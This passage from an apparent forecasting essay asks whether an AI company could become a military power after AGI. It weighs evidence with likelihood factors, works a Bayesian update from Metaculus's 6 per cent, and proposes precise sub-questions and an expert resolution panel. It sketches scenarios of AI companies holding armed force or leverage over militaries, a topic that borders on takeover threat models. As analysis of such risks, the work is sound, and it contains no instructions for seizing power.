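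The results range from 1 to 75 per cent, a wider spread than the one between the low and high cases. Two forecasters could therefore agree on every fact about AI companies and governments and still give very different answers.

### Evidence to watch for

The factor given for each piece of evidence below is how many times more likely we would be to see that evidence if the answer were going to be Yes than if it were going to be No. A factor of 3 is fairly strong evidence for Yes, a factor of 1 leaves the forecast unchanged, and anything below 1 favours No. The factors are rough judgements and use the middle case's definition of military power.

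| Evidence | Favours | Rough factor | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI company owns armed machines and decides when they fire | Yes, strongly | 10 | No known case |
| Most of a major army's firepower runs on one developer's AI, with no independent off switch | Yes, strongly | 5 | Nowhere close |
| A military tries to replace a supplier's model and still can't after a year | Yes, moderately | 3 | The Pentagon replaced Claude in about seven months |
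| One developer stays more than a year ahead of all others | Yes, moderately | 3 | Leads last weeks or months |
| A military has only one supplier for an important AI system | Yes, weakly | 1.5 | The Pentagon has agreements with several |
| A government licenses companies to attack targets that officials approve | Yes, weakly | 1.2 | A US programme exists |
| A government buys a small stake with no say over decisions | Neither | 1 | Under discussion |
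| A government takes control of the leading developer | No, strongly | 0.2 | No known case |

Being the only supplier is weak evidence because it may not last, as Anthropic found in 2026. A failed attempt to replace a supplier is better evidence.

The American programme for private cyber attacks would be stronger evidence if it gave companies more freedom. It excludes hackers run by a foreign government, but according to Mondaq's *White House Launches Program For Private Sector Cyber Operations*, officials presume that a criminal group is independent unless there is "clear intelligence" that it isn't. A company could therefore attack hackers who work partly for a state, with some risk of retaliation. The programme gives companies no new legal powers or protections. According to Mondaq's *License To Hack?*, they could still face civil claims for collateral damage, and the departments in charge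 had 60 days, until 11 October, to write operating procedures. If later rules let companies choose their own targets or protected them from lawsuits, a factor of 3 or 4 would be more appropriate.

Government shareholdings are harder to interpret. *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake* (Moon, 2026) described a Financial Times report that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had suggested that leading AI companies each give 5 per cent of their equity to US sovereign funds. Asked later about stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, President Trump answered "I might", according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. Townhall's *Trump Pushes Federal Stake in Nvidia As Cabinet Official Warns Against It* (2026) reported that at the start of December he was also considering a stake in Nvidia, although he hadn't raised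 it with the company and his treasury secretary opposed it.

These ideas are modeled on the government's stake in Intel, which came without a board seat. With a similar stake in an AI developer, officials would learn little about the company's plans, and the Treasury would have a reason to want the company to grow. It would be real evidence for No if the government gained voting rights, a veto over military uses or a majority holding.

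### One update, worked through

Suppose a forecaster starts at Metaculus's 6 per cent, then learns that a major military has spent a year trying to replace a supplier's model and failed. Out of 100 possible futures, she expects 6 to end in Yes and 94 in No. She thinks such a failure would happen in 60 per cent of the Yes futures and 20 per cent of the No futures, which gives 3.6 Yes futures and 18.8 No futures. She should therefore raise her estimate of Yes to 3.6 out of 22.4, or about 16 per cent.

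Using odds gives the same answer more quickly. Six per cent is odds of 6 to 94. Multiplying the first number by three gives odds of 18 to 94, which is a probability of 18/112, or 16 per cent.

If the five years pass without such a failure, 2.4 Yes futures and 75.2 No futures remain under the same assumptions, so her estimate should fall to about 3 per cent. People often forget to lower their estimates when nothing happens, and update only after something dramatic.

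The updated estimate depends as much on the starting estimate as on the evidence. After the same news, someone who started at 5 per cent, the bottom of Metaculus's early 2025 range, would move to 14 per cent, while someone who started at 26 per cent, the top of that range, would move to 51 per cent.

Multiplying the table's factors can also count the same evidence more than once. A developer that was more than a year ahead would probably be the military's only supplier, and attempts to replace it would probably fail. These three observations mostly reflect the size of the developer's lead, so their combined factor is probably nearer 4 than the 13.5 obtained by multiplying them (3 × 1.5 × 3). A factor of 4 would raise the estimate from 6 per cent to about 20 per cent, whereas 13.5 would raise it to 46 per cent.

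### A question that could resolve cleanly

Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* recommend a test from Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting. A question passes if a clairvoyant who sees the future perfectly could say definitively whether the event had happened. One of the guidelines' examples of a question that does poorly is "Will the US decline as a world power?" "Will an AI company be a military power?" has much the same problem, because a clairvoyant could describe every drone and contract in 2035 and still not know the answer.

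The guidelines suggest replacing a vague question with several specific ones. Metaculus gives the example of asking for the United States' future score in the *Freedom in the World* report instead of asking when the country will collapse. For AI companies, there could be one question for each meaning of military power, all about the day exactly five years after AGI:

- *Own force*: Does an AI company own or lease at least 1,000 armed drones, robots or vehicles that it can order to fire without a government official's approval?
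- *Own capability*: In the past two years, has a government testing body reported that a model the company holds can break into well-defended critical systems without human help?
- *Supplier leverage*: Since AGI arrived, has an AI company made a state's armed forces cancel or suspend an operation for at least seven days by refusing or withdrawing a service?
- *Captured force*: Do an AI company's leaders control at least a tenth of a state's combat forces without the consent of its lawful government?

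The thresholds are arbitrary but explicit. Legal texts could supply some of the definitions. *AI Warning Signs*, a Manifold market on whether AI competition will lead one country to threaten or attack another, takes its definition of aggression from a United Nations General Assembly resolution. "Armed" could mean carrying an item on the US munitions list.

Each question also needs a single test for AGI. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will any national government publicly declare that artificial general intelligence (AGI) has been achieved* shows how far definitions differ. A definition from Google DeepMind researchers requires AI to do only somewhat better than an unskilled person across a wide range of non-physical tasks, while OpenAI's charter requires it to outperform people at most economically valuable work. The simplest solution is to start the five years on the date that settles Metaculus's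 existing question about the first general AI system, and to give the new questions no fixed closing year.

A company under government control should not count. Manifold's market on nationalisation has a usable list of conditions, including government appointment or approval of executives and a rule that only the government may distribute the company's products. Its listed sources include official documents and company filings, and if the result is still unclear after 30 extra days, it resolves No. That default is reasonable for nationalisation, which is hard to hide, but would be a poor choice for military power because secret weapons don't appear in company filings.

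An expert panel could settle the cases that public documents can't. The workshop's organisers similarly planned that, if nobody ran their test for AIR-10, a panel of AI experts familiar with the system would judge whether it had met the threshold. But Metaculus wants only its own administrators to resolve questions, and it normally rejects any that would take them more than about 15 minutes. The panel would therefore have to advise the administrators, and the question's rules would require them to follow a majority finding unless there was clear evidence of a mistake.

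Seven members would probably be enough, with expertise in military procurement, cyber operations, AI testing and the law of armed conflict. None should work for an AI company or own shares in one. An independent body could choose them and a few reserves when AGI arrives, since nobody can be sure who will be available or independent years from now. They should vote separately before discussing the evidence, then vote again and publish their reasons. At least two should have security clearance, though they might not be able to explain everything they had seen.

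The panel should decide only whether the facts meet the written thresholds. If it judged whether a company seems powerful, forecasters would have to predict the members' opinions as well as future events. If the panel can't reach a majority within 90 days, Metaculus should annul the question, because defaulting to No would reward forecasters who were wrong whenever a company had hidden its weapons well.

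Metaculus strongly discourages changing a question once forecasting has begun, so these would have to be new questions alongside will_aldred's. Keeping the original open would also be useful. If its forecast stayed close to the forecast for own force and far below the one for supplier leverage, that would be good evidence that its forecasters take "military power" to mean own force.
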